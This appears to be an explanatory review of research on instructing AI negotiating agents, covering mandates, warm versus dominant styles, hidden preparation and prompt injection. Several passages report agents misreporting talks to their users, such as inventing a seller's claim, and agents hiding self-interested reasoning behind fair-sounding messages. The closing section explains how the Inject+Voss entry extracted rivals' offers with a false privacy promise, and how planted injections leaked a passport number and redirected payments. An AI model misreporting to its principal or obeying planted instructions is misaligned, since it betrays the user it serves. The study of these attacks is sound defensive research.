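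An interview with a real principal can also bring out facts they forgot to write down, but only if they know the answer. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, includes "triggered preferences", which people form only once the agent shows them something relevant. A tenant may have no view on parking until the agent mentions that the street requires a permit, so asking about parking beforehand would not help. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues more broadly that people often build their preferences with the help of the agent's questions, examples and explanations. On this view, an agent should explain what a choice involves before asking for a decision. An interview can still miss a lot, as it did for Anthropic's book-trading agents, which had only a short chat to go on.

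### Structured limits

A mandate like Ethan's removes most of the ambiguity about what the agent may accept. Liu's results suggest that writing such a mandate is worthwhile, because agents seldom broke an absolute limit. The results also show that a written limit is not enough to make an agent dependable.

Liu tried several additional instructions on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Without them, the model achieved the right outcome with no breach in 30% of negotiations. Having the agent complete a checklist of its duties before every action did not change that figure. A longer set of loyalty instructions, taken from another benchmark, reduced leaks of confidential information from 54% of negotiations to 35%. But it also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and overall success fell from 30% to 23%.

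A third addition was a program that checked binding steps against the mandate. Deals beyond the limit fell from 4% to zero, and unapproved steps fell from 12% to 2%. Overall success rose only to 33%, an increase that could be due to chance. The gain was small because the program did not read the agent's messages and so could not stop it from revealing secrets. For a principal who mainly wants to avoid an unauthorized contract, such a check looks better than another paragraph of instructions.

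Telling an agent exactly how much each issue matters doesn't guarantee an agreement that reflects those priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents bargained over several issues with known values, but their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers instead of those values.

### Questions during the negotiation

Two results favor having the agent ask questions. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, users who stayed involved throughout gained about twice as much as those who spoke only at the start. In Liu's benchmark, asking takes the agent one turn and makes an otherwise unauthorized step authorized.

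But the principal then depends on the agent's account of the talks. When the user was fully involved, agents misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative in about 13% of runs. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this behavior appeared even when the user was passive.

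Many of the false reports seem to come when the agent asks for approval. When Pan and colleagues removed the step in which the user consents to the final deal, on a subset of the models and games, the share of runs in which an agent misled its user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and payouts hardly changed. But without that step, the user can't veto the deal. Letting users read the agents' exchange did not make the reports more accurate, though it would let a careful user catch the errors. It might be safer for software to copy the actual offer from the record into the approval request, so that the user doesn't have to rely on a summary.

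### Practice runs

There is less evidence that practice runs help. The MIT entrants could watch their agents bargain before submitting, but there was no comparison group without practice. A single trial would have shown Loser's author that the model took "worst" to mean stubborn. Practice on one case can also introduce a fault, as may have happened with Mr. Nice Guy's table. Trying the instruction in both roles and on more than one kind of deal should reduce that risk.

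Principals need some outside check, because they are poor judges of how well they have explained themselves. Ellis and Huang asked people whether they would prefer an agent that worked from their prompt or from their past choices. People did not pick the agent that did better for them significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The agent that used past choices did better for about half the participants and the one that used prompts did better for about a quarter, with no difference for the rest.

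This suggests that a principal could easily supplement a written instruction with a few sample deals, marking the ones they would accept. In the lottery experiment, two choices provided as much information as a whole prompt. A contract with several terms would probably need more examples, and nobody seems to have tried this with negotiating agents.

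## Do warm or dominant instructions win?

In the MIT competition, agents with warmer instructions did better overall because they closed more deals, though usually on slightly worse terms. Agents with dominant instructions got better terms in two of the four cases, with no detectable difference in how often they closed deals.

### Measuring the effect of style

Vaccaro and colleagues compared agents' results with the separate warmth and dominance scores that GPT-4.5 gave their instructions. The scores rate the text of the instructions, not how the agents behaved.

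For each case, the researchers fitted a regression that includes both scores:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error

Here b₁ is the average difference in outcome between instructions that are one point apart in warmth but equal in dominance, and b₂ is the same for dominance. Whether the agents reached a deal is a yes-or-no outcome, so the researchers used the logistic version of the regression for it. An agent's 392 results in a case all depend on one instruction, so they are not independent. The researchers therefore clustered the standard errors by agent and by pair, which widens the margins of error.

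They ran the regressions once over all negotiations, including impasses, and once over completed deals only. The table shows their coefficients multiplied by 50, which is the difference in value claimed between two instructions 50 points apart on one scale. "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Case | Warmth +50, all negotiations | Warmth +50, deals only | Dominance +50, all negotiations | Dominance +50, deals only |
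|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00 (n.s.) | +$0.50 (n.s.) |
| Chair | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (n.s.) | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points (n.s.) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points (n.s.) | +10 points (n.s.) |

Over all negotiations, warmer instructions did better in every case. The differences are large compared with the spread between entries. In both contract cases, agents with 50 more points of warmth had average scores about one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average entry and one in the top sixth. But these differences are small compared with the luck in any single negotiation. The two style scores together explain about 1% of the variation in individual rental results and 0.3% in employment results.

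The evidence for dominance is weaker. Dominance improved the overall result only in the chair sale, and it improved the terms of completed deals only in the chair sale and the employment contract. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, but dominance had no significant effect on the closing rate in any of the four cases. In everyday speech, an aggressive negotiator is both dominant and cold, but in these regressions only coldness was associated with closing fewer deals.

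Dominance slightly reduced the value that the two sides created in completed contracts. An instruction 50 points more dominant was associated with a loss of about 7 points out of 4,300 in the employment case and 17 out of 5,500 in the rental case. A loss this small is little reason for a principal to avoid firmness.

Counterparts were also more satisfied with warm agents, mainly because they more often reached a deal with them. In the chair sale, 50 points of warmth raised counterparts' average satisfaction rating by about 0.25 across all negotiations, but by only 0.01 in completed deals.

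Therapist 2.0 scored high on both scales. To test whether this combination brings an extra benefit, Vaccaro and colleagues added the product of the two scores to their regressions. The added term was significant in one of 24 regressions on negotiation outcomes, about what chance would produce. Adding firmness to a warm instruction therefore seems to bring only the ordinary benefit of firmness. But the estimates are not very precise, and for two rental instructions 50 points apart on both scales, they are consistent with a bonus or a penalty of roughly 100 points.

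### Why more deals can outweigh worse terms

An agent's average result depends on how often it closes, what it gets when it does, and what it gets when it doesn't:

expected value = P(deal) × value of a deal + P(impasse) × value of an impasse

Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 2,000 points per deal, while a cold, dominant one closes 65% and earns 2,400. (These numbers are invented.)

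| | Warm agent | Dominant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse worth 0 | 0.80 × 2,000 = 1,600 | 0.65 × 2,400 = 1,560 |
| Impasse worth 500 | 1,600 + 0.20 × 500 = 1,700 | 1,560 + 0.35 × 500 = 1,735 |

When an impasse is worth nothing, the warm agent scores 40 points more than the dominant one. When an impasse is worth 500 points, as in the competition's contract cases, the dominant agent leads by 35 because it reaches an impasse more often and collects those 500 points. The two agents tie when an impasse is worth about 267 points. A tougher agent therefore suits a principal with a good outside option better than one who badly needs the deal.

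An impasse in the chair sale always scores zero, so a better outside option reduces the gain from each deal. Subtracting 500 from every contract result would likewise lower both agents' averages by 500 without changing their order.

The same formula gives the size of warmth's effect on closing in the real data. In the employment case, 50 points of warmth lowered an agent's score by 33 points in each completed deal, or about 23 points per negotiation, since 69% of negotiations closed. The agent's overall average was still 112 points higher, so extra deals must have added about 135 points. A deal was worth about 1,640 points more than an impasse, which implies that the closing rate was about 8 percentage points higher. The same calculation gives about 9 percentage points for the chair, 13 for the rental contract and 20 for the table.

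These gains depend on a counterpart that is willing to leave. Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In the formula, the probability of a deal is then high whatever the agent's tone. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite a similar result from a 2006 study by Sinaceur and Tiedens, in which human negotiators who expressed anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives.

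An agent also gained from its counterpart's warmth, and gained more from it than from its own. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's scores to the rental regression, a 50-point increase in the agent's own warmth was worth about 228 points to the agent, and the same increase in the counterpart's warmth was worth 325. Warmth on either side makes a deal more likely. Once there is a deal, however, the agent loses about 88 points from its own warmth and gains about 84 from its counterpart's. Part of the benefit of a warm instruction therefore goes to the other principal.

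### Three chair sales

Three of the chair negotiations described earlier illustrate the two parts of the formula. The seller's outside option is $40 and the buyer's is $120.

| Entry | Warmth | Dominance | Result | Seller claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | Sells at $80 | $40 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | Refuses $120, no sale | $0 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | Sells at $126 | $86 |

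Mr. Nice Guy's agent closed the deal but gave away half of the possible gain. The agent opened at $100, and the buyer asked for a price "closer to" the store's $120, which was literally an offer to pay more. The agent thanked the buyer and lowered its price.

The Art of the Deal's agent lost its sale, but its rudeness may not have been the cause. The store charged $20 less, so a polite seller that insisted on $140 would probably have lost this buyer too. The game is therefore stronger evidence against setting an unrealistic minimum price than against using a cold tone.

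Therapist 2.0's agent made small, friendly concessions to a buyer that mentioned the store only once, at the start, and never threatened to buy there.

A competent buyer would have refused to pay $126 to any seller, friendly or rude. The buyer facing The Art of the Deal also offered $125 at one point, which was more than the store's price. Some of the gains from holding out in this competition therefore came from opponents that forgot their alternatives. Against a buyer that always remembers the store, an agent following Therapist 2.0's instruction could still claim up to $80, but only if it recognized when to stop.

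### What warm and dominant agents wrote

Vaccaro and colleagues also measured the language in the transcripts. Agents whose instructions were 50 points warmer expressed thanks about 0.15 more times per message, asked 0.2 more questions per message, and wrote messages two or three words longer. Their wording was also more positive and slightly closer to the counterpart's. Dominant instructions reduced thanks by about the same amount and lengthened negotiations by about two messages. Warmth did not significantly change the number of messages.

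The two preprints disagree on some of these markers. In the first, dominant agents asked more direct questions and hedged less, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents were extracting information. In the regressions of the July 2025 version, asking questions was associated with warmth instead, and dominant agents hedged slightly more. The later version describes its own word lists and counts, so a change in method may explain the difference. Advice to ask many questions because dominant negotiators do so would rest on a result that the later version did not find.

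Thanks and questions may have helped warm agents close more deals, but so may asking for less, since a lower price makes agreement easier in any tone. The chair sale offers the best evidence that tone itself matters, because warmer agents closed about 9 percentage points more often and their prices were not detectably worse.

Another weakness of comparing completed deals is that some close only because the agent is warm. These are probably the difficult ones, in which the two sides were far apart and the terms were poor. They count towards the warm agents' average, but the same negotiations end in impasse for cold agents and are left out of theirs. Warm agents could therefore appear to get worse terms even if they did just as well in every deal that a cold agent would also have closed. The loss of 90 points per rental deal may overstate the effect of friendliness.

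### The parallel with Axelrod's tournaments

In Axelrod's tournaments, computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Nearly all the high-scoring programs were "nice", meaning they were never the first to betray. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that the success of warm agents is a striking parallel to this result.

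The two results probably have different causes. Axelrod's programs met the same opponent repeatedly, so a betrayal could bring retaliation in the next round. The MIT agents kept no memory between negotiations, and a counterpart could punish rudeness only by leaving the current one. Axelrod's niceness is also a rule about conduct, while the warmth score largely measures manner. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth even though its agent was instructed to exploit anything the other side let slip.

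Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings could either strengthen the effect of warmth or change the best balance between warmth and firmness. There is some evidence from people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances over many turns. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the tactics in players' messages. Building rapport correlated with gaining territory that game year at 0.20, giving compliments at 0.15, and discussing concrete moves at 0.24. All eight tactics they labelled, including apologies, had positive correlations, so part of the pattern may be that players with good prospects have more to talk about.

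### How far the competition supports "warmth wins"

MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation* summarizes the finding for managers as "Warmth wins" and contrasts agents that build rapport with agents that focus on dominance. The contrast is misleading because an instruction can ask for both warmth and dominance. Curhan and Vaccaro are more careful in Walsh's article, which adds that warmth alone was not enough and agents also had to advocate for their own interests.

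Nobody assigned the styles at random, which is the main difficulty. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written longer, clearer or more complete ones, and the regressions include only warmth and dominance. The entry called Loser scored zero on both scales, so any poor results count as evidence for warmth, even though its author was not trying to win.

Vaccaro and colleagues defend their short list of variables by arguing that adding many more could make the estimates unstable and obscure the effects they wanted to measure. They also point out that every agent met every other, so warm agents did not face easier opponents. When they added the counterparts' scores, the estimates for an agent's own style barely changed. This rules out easier opponents as an explanation, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed only the tone of an existing instruction to make it warmer.

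GPT-4o-mini also played every side, so whether an agent walks away from an insult or pays six dollars more to someone pleasant depends on that model. In their later paper, Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that different models may express the same personality differently, and they call for replication across models and prompts. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude models traded on behalf of employees, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect.

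The results also depend on who entered. Each agent's score is an average over 196 opponents, and agents did best against warm ones. If most entrants had written dominant instructions, average scores would have been lower, and the advantage of warmth could have been larger or smaller. We can't tell which from the regressions, because they have no term for the interaction between an agent's warmth and its opponent's.

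A language model rated how satisfied counterparts were, and such ratings match people's own only moderately. This casts some doubt on the claim that warm agents leave a better impression on people, but not on the finding that warm agents closed more deals with other agents.

Vaccaro and Curhan now treat the best mix of warmth and dominance as an open question. They propose setting each to a level, such as 50 out of 100, and running many negotiations at every combination. The same method could test whether an agent should begin warmly and become firmer later, when the sides have to commit to a price. They caution that the scale may be uneven, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 could change an agent's behavior more or less than raising it from 70 to 80.

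Research on human negotiators is also mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 2019 paper by Jeong, Minson and colleagues, who found that communicating warmly led to worse economic results in bargaining over a price. Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson found in 2006 that deliberate displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions. The expected-value formula can reconcile a higher closing rate with worse terms, but it can't explain why friendliness won concessions in one study and led to worse economic results in another.

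A third study, by Barry and Friedman in 1998, found that agreeable people were at a disadvantage when bargaining over one issue but not over several. The MIT agents do not fit this pattern. Among completed deals, warmer agents got worse results in the table sale and in both multi-issue contracts, but not detectably worse results in the chair sale.

### Experiments that assign a personality

When researchers choose an agent's personality themselves, a difference in results can't be due to warm authors being better writers. Most such experiments use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The trait closest to warmth is agreeableness, which covers kindness, trust and cooperation. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, the anchoring study, is useful here because it draws each agent's level of every trait at random from six possible values.

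In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents bargained over consumer goods such as a replacement remote control. When both sides had low agreeableness, neither conceded and only 1% of negotiations ended in agreement. By comparison, even the least successful agent in the MIT final closed 39% of its rental negotiations. Because both agents were disagreeable, the 1% result doesn't show how one would do against a friendlier opponent.

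*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) had simulated job candidates negotiate an offer with an AI hiring manager, and varied personality only on the candidates' side. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time, while disagreeable ones never did. Yet the agreeable candidates' average score was only about 25% higher (5,227.5 points versus 4,180), presumably because the scoring gives substantial credit when talks fail.

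The wording of these personalities probably exaggerates the effect. The prompt for low agreeableness in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) includes the words "harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) notes that adjectives such as "cold" and "harsh" mix the trait with plain negativity, and its own personality descriptions use neutral wording with one strength and one caveat each. A principal who leaves out the pleasantries is not asking for a hostile agent, so experiments with hostile adjectives are more relevant to entries like The Art of the Deal than to merely businesslike instructions.

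Other results point the opposite way. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares disputes between people with disputes between language models. More agreeable GPT-4 agents got lower scores as buyers and as sellers, while no personality trait predicted people's scores. GPT-4 and Gemini were also more likely to walk away when their personality differed sharply from their partner's, but people were not. If other models behave this way, a warm agent's closing rate would depend on how many of its opponents are also warm.

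Aggressive personas also did better in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, but the scoring left out most of the losses from failed deals. Cold agents in the MIT competition lost their points through such failures.

Aggressive offers can be profitable even when the other side often refuses them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though others frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. These games involve several players and continue over time, so a rejected proposal need not end the bargaining, whereas in the MIT chair sale a buyer who left did not come back. Also, the statistical agents' aggression was in the terms they proposed, and a principal can ask for demanding terms and a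 friendly tone in the same instruction.

Testing whether politeness itself closes deals would require fixing the agent's offers and varying only the words around them. An experiment described by the Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, comes close to this with human negotiators. It randomly assigns them to receive warm or dominant AI suggestions for their chat messages as they bargain with each other. However, the suggestions could change what people offer as well as how they phrase it.

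## Does it help to tell the agent to prepare and to hide its reasoning?

Written preparation seems to help models that otherwise answer immediately, such as the GPT-4o-mini agents in the MIT competition. Newer models reason before they reply without being told to, and there is little evidence that telling them to prepare improves their results.

The best-known case for preparation is NegoMate, which won the competition. Its author had the agent write a long analysis before bargaining and hide it from the other side.

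### NegoMate's preparation

The analysis has nine sections. Vaccaro and colleagues print the first, and in their first preprint they group the whole into five steps:

1. The agent sums up its role, states its main goal, and lists and ranks its other goals. For each one it gives an example of how the goal might affect the negotiation.
2. It estimates how much each feature of the item matters and connects this to its goals.
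3. It sets an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, and notes any market facts that support its price.
4. It works out what the counterpart probably cares about, and what each side knows that the other doesn't.
5. It compares several strategies in a decision matrix, a table that rates options against criteria, and picks tactics for different situations.

The agent then writes a summary under six headings: opening stance, key arguments, concession plan, target outcome, bottom line and creative alternatives. It uses this summary as a guide for the rest of the talks.

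Negotiation courses have long taught most of these steps, but according to MIT Sloan, no human negotiator could realistically repeat them before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

In the printed chair game, NegoMate's agent was the seller. It wrote that its main goal was the highest possible price, followed by a quick sale, avoiding the store's $40, and staying on good terms with the buyer. It planned to go down to $100 but no lower. Mr. Nice Guy's agent had no such rule and let the price fall to $80.

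Preparation gave the agent a firm limit of $100, but this was not a true walk-away point, since the seller gains from any price above $40. With a buyer who would pay at most $90, an agent that stuck to this plan would have missed a $50 gain.

### Why it helps to write before answering

A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. If the model has to reply at once, it chooses a price without first reasoning in writing. But if it first writes that the store would pay $40 for the chair and charge $120 for a similar one, it can use both figures when it makes an offer. This written step-by-step reasoning is called chain-of-thought.

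In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts and told every agent to refuse any deal that would lose it money. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself, 36% of its agreements still left one side with an expected loss. Across all the models, most of these mistakes came from buyers agreeing to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods. The agents often made these mistakes while writing confidently about strategy, so a well-written plan can still contain bad arithmetic.

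### Keeping the analysis from the counterpart

A preparation like NegoMate's contains what the other side would like to know. A buyer who reads that the seller will accept $100 has no reason to offer more. Agents in Liu's benchmark got worse deals when they revealed their limits.

NegoMate told the agent to put its analysis between labelled tags. The tags hide the analysis only if a program removes the text between them, as happens in NegotiationArena.

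Some models can't reliably keep private and public text apart. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* measured how often agents broke the required format in a way that exposed their private plans. GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters never did. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so in 39% to 46% of their answers, and one with 1.5 billion did so in 67%. Telling a small model to write down a secret plan may therefore do more harm than good.

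Correct formatting also doesn't stop an agent from revealing its plan in the public message. In the chair game, the buyer offered $80, then $100, then $90. NegoMate's agent replied, "I will accept your offer of $100", although the buyer's current offer was $90. In a second message, it thanked the buyer for offering $90 and asked for $110. The buyer proposed $100 again, and they agreed on that price.

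Despite its preparation, the agent had lost track of the current offer and had told the buyer the lowest price in its plan. The mistake may have cost the seller no money, because the buyer had already offered $100 once. The seller still claimed $60 of the $80 available. But a stricter buyer might have treated the first message as a binding acceptance, or refused to deal with a seller that accepted a price and then asked for more.

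Hidden reasoning also lets an agent's messages differ from its motives. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare agents' messages with their private reasoning, and found agents that appealed to fairness in public while reasoning privately about their own profit. A principal who objects to this would need to read the private reasoning as well as the messages.

### What NegoMate's results show

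NegoMate ranked first in points earned in the two contract cases, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. MIT Sloan calls it the overall winner. Walsh credits it with the best outcomes "across all performance indicators", which must mean the indicators combined, since it did not rank first on all of them.

All three rankings largely reflect how often NegoMate closed deals. In the first preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues report a closing rate of 81% for NegoMate, compared with averages of 63% to 69% in the final cases.

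Closing more often would account for about three quarters of the best entry's lead over the average entry. The average entry earned 1,767 points per negotiation, and the best, presumably NegoMate, earned 2,171. An agent that closed 81% of its contract negotiations on average terms would earn about 2,070. The estimate is rough because the 81% also covers price negotiations.

The reason NegoMate closed so many deals is less clear. Preparation is a plausible explanation, since an agent that has written down how little it would get without a deal may be less likely to walk away from a good offer. But the author also told it to look for mutually beneficial solutions and never to name a price first. Either instruction could have helped, as could the prompt's length and clarity.

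One prompt had to finish first, and any technique it contained would then look like a winning technique. Other entrants may have asked for similar preparation and finished in the middle of the table. Luck in individual games is not a serious worry over so many negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test AI-specific strategies systematically. A simple test would be to rerun NegoMate without the preparation, leaving everything else unchanged.

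### Tests that add or remove reasoning steps

The Amsterdam researchers ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, in a different sort of negotiation. Six parties discuss five issues in building a sports complex. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. The lead negotiator proposes the final deal, which passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including two with a veto.

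The full prompt has agents go through five steps in private: score earlier proposals, infer what the others want, list candidate deals, choose one, and plan for later rounds. The researchers then removed some or all of the steps.

| Reasoning steps in the prompt | Final deal passes | Proposals below the agent's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8.9% |
| All five | 70% | 2.7% |
| No candidate list | 70% | 1.9% |
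| No candidate list or planning | 70% | 1.9% |
| No candidate list or scoring of earlier proposals | 80% | 11.2% |
| Only choosing and planning | 70% | 10.8% |

Each row is based on only about ten games, so the difference between 30% and 70% in any one comparison could be chance. The five versions with reasoning steps together succeeded in about 36 of 50 games, which is harder to attribute to chance, so some ordered reasoning probably helps this model.

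In the table, agents using all five steps did no better than those using choosing and planning alone, and the best version left out two steps. In that version, the lead negotiator gradually gave up some of its own points to improve the deal for the group, whereas agents using all five steps tended to favor deals that were good for themselves.

Scoring earlier proposals had the clearest effect on its own. Agents that did this seldom made an offer below their own minimum, while agents that skipped it made such offers in roughly one case in ten. A principal who mainly worries about bad arithmetic could ask for only this step.

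Agents without any reasoning steps came up with an acceptable deal at some point in every game, but most of their games ended on a different one. Their main problem was failing to recognize a good deal and keep it.

The researchers also had the lead negotiator skip the talks and work out a final deal alone. In many versions of the game, this did about as well as negotiating. The game's public description includes party names such as "Environmental League", which make it fairly easy to guess what each side wants. Thinking about the counterpart's priorities can evidently help when the case description contains good clues, but those clues also make the game a better test of preparation than of bargaining.

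Knowing what the other side wants isn't enough if the agent's offers don't reflect it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* compares agents' beliefs about their counterparts with how their offers change from turn to turn. It found that opening offers strongly shaped the final deals, which suggests that the fourth step of a plan like NegoMate's can be accurate and still have little effect.

### Models that reason without an order to do so

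Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they reply. The software usually keeps this reasoning separate from the answer, and users can often set how much the model reasons. These reasoning models already negotiate well. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an agent built on one of them, GPT-5, negotiated against business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training and did about as well as they did.

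Liang and Xu tested whether more reasoning improves bargaining. In their game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Each extra round of talks reduces what both sides get. The researchers ran 240 negotiations between GPT-5.2 agents at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds to agree | Share of possible value, ignoring delay | Share of possible value after delay | Buyer's share |
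|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

Every negotiation ended in a deal. More effort made the agents agree sooner, which preserved more value when deals lost value over time, but most of this gain came from raising effort from low to medium. The differences between medium and high were not statistically significant. Neither were the changes in the buyer's share or in the total value before the loss from delay.

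A principal with a deadline may therefore want to avoid the lowest reasoning setting. The experiment showed no sign that extra reasoning gets better terms, but both agents had the same setting, so if more reasoning makes an agent a tougher bargainer, the two effects could have cancelled out. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the stronger model got a larger share in either role. Pairing a high-effort agent with a low-effort one would show whether more reasoning gives a similar advantage.

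Reasoning models also made far fewer deals at a loss. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (the weakest reasoning model in the main experiment), and close to zero for the stronger reasoning models. Some of this gap may come from general progress, because the two models without built-in reasoning were also the oldest. Whatever the cause, written preparation has fewer such mistakes left to prevent in reasoning models.

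No published experiment appears to have tested a reasoning model on the same negotiation with and without a plan like NegoMate's. The closest evidence comes from Liu's checklist of duties, which did not change the agent's success rate, but reviewing a list of duties is quite different from working out a strategy.

A new model's built-in reasoning normally stays private. But if an old prompt tells the agent to write its analysis between tags, the agent may put its plan in the reply, where the counterpart can read it unless a program removes it.

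Telling a model to prepare might still help if it changes what the model thinks about. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned about which side could better afford to wait, and its opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the available value. GPT-5.2 thought more about fair splits and covering its costs. Qwen3-Max showed little reasoning and, as a seller, mostly added a margin to its costs. When the three models bargained with one another, Gemini kept 48% of the value as a seller, GPT 43% and Qwen 27%.

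The three models differ in many other ways, so their reasoning may not be the cause. But if it is, a principal would gain more from telling the agent to work out who would be hurt most by a delay than from telling it to think carefully.

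## Can an instruction turn the other side's agent against its principal?

In the MIT competition, the entry Inject+Voss had its agent send a message that led opposing agents to disclose the offers they were planning to make, and it finished second in value claimed. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many newer models also followed instructions planted in a counterpart's text, although the best commercial models ignored the crude ones.

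### Why an agent may obey the other side

A negotiating agent reads its principal's instruction and the counterpart's messages as one continuous text. Developers mark where the system prompt ends and train models to give it priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so a model may still treat a sentence from the counterpart as an order.

Training also rewards models for helping whoever is writing to them. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that this habit is wrong for a negotiator, because the party writing to the agent may be trying to gain at the expense of the agent's principal.

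Prompt injection is text that another agent mistakes for an order, causing that agent to act against its own principal. In one of Liu's simulated negotiations, Google's Gemma-4-12B sent its customer's passport number and home address after the counterpart's message included a fake compliance check that required agents to confirm them.

Ordinary persuasion gives the other side's agent a reason to prefer something else. The agent may then choose badly, but it is still choosing on its principal's behalf. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seller agents try to talk buyer agents out of their first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. In sales scenarios, adding product photos or community-style posts made the pitch about 17% more effective than text alone.

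A bluff is a misleading statement about the deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), a seller's agent that could accept as little as $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". A buyer that knows what the item costs elsewhere can ignore such a statement. An injection is harder to guard against because it can work without changing what the buyer believes about the deal.

The categories overlap. Inject+Voss relied on a lie, as a bluff does, but the lie was about who would read the reply.

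### How Inject+Voss worked

The agent asked its counterpart to list its offers, from the first to the best and final one, and falsely said the list would stay private. If the counterpart complied, the agent accepted the best offer. Otherwise, the agent answered every offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", a stock question from Chris Voss, the author of a popular negotiation book.

Most people would distrust the assurance, since they would be sending the list to the party that promised not to read it. The assurance may seem plausible to a model, because a model can't check where its output goes and some negotiation software, such as NegotiationArena, does remove marked text before passing a message on.

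In the printed chair sale, the agent accepted $120, which gave the seller the entire $80 gain. The injection got the buyer to offer that price before the seller had made any counteroffer. It revealed nothing new about the buyer's outside option, because the buyer had already quoted $120 as the store's price in its first message.

Unlike many agents, Inject+Voss also had a rule for using what it learned. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over groceries, each against a copy of itself. In some games only one side knew the other's limit, and game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With all five models, the uninformed side took more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, for example, buyers that didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the available gain. Uninformed agents opened with more extreme offers and conceded less than informed agents.

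Venkit and colleagues found something similar in car sales with ten terms to settle. Sellers that learned the buyer's priorities got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. An agent that merely extracts a secret may gain nothing from it. Inject+Voss avoided this problem by specifying exactly which offer the agent should take.

It is unclear how much of the entry's success came from the injection. The stock question and a demanding rule for accepting offers could also have raised its prices, and a high rank doesn't show how often opponents complied. Running the same instruction without the false assurance would help separate these effects.

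### What the low satisfaction score shows

Inject+Voss lost the overall ranking because it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart subjective value. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a sign that exploitation has limits, and connect it with research on people that found exploitative tactics damage relationships and make agreement less likely.

However, the penalty came from the scoring. It would not have mattered to a principal who cares only about the price of a single chair, and by that standard Inject+Voss was one of the best entries in the competition.

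An agent that answers every offer with the same question could lose deals, and so earn poor ratings, even without an injection, so the low score may not be a reaction to the trick.

In business, a supplier that later discovered the trick could refuse to deal with that customer again or warn others. The MIT agents kept no memory between negotiations, so the competition provides no evidence of how much this would harm the customer.

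### How often current models give in

The competition ran on GPT-4o-mini. The larger GPT-4o also proved easy to manipulate in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents in a simulated market. Customers' agents chose among restaurants or contractors, some of which had planted manipulative text in their descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or one of two prompt injections. The milder injection was an order to pick the business, and the stronger one was a fake emergency alert about its competitors.

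Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the business that planted them. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

Agents that resisted prompt injection could still be exploited in simpler ways. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal it received, so a business could make the sale by replying first, without deceiving anyone.

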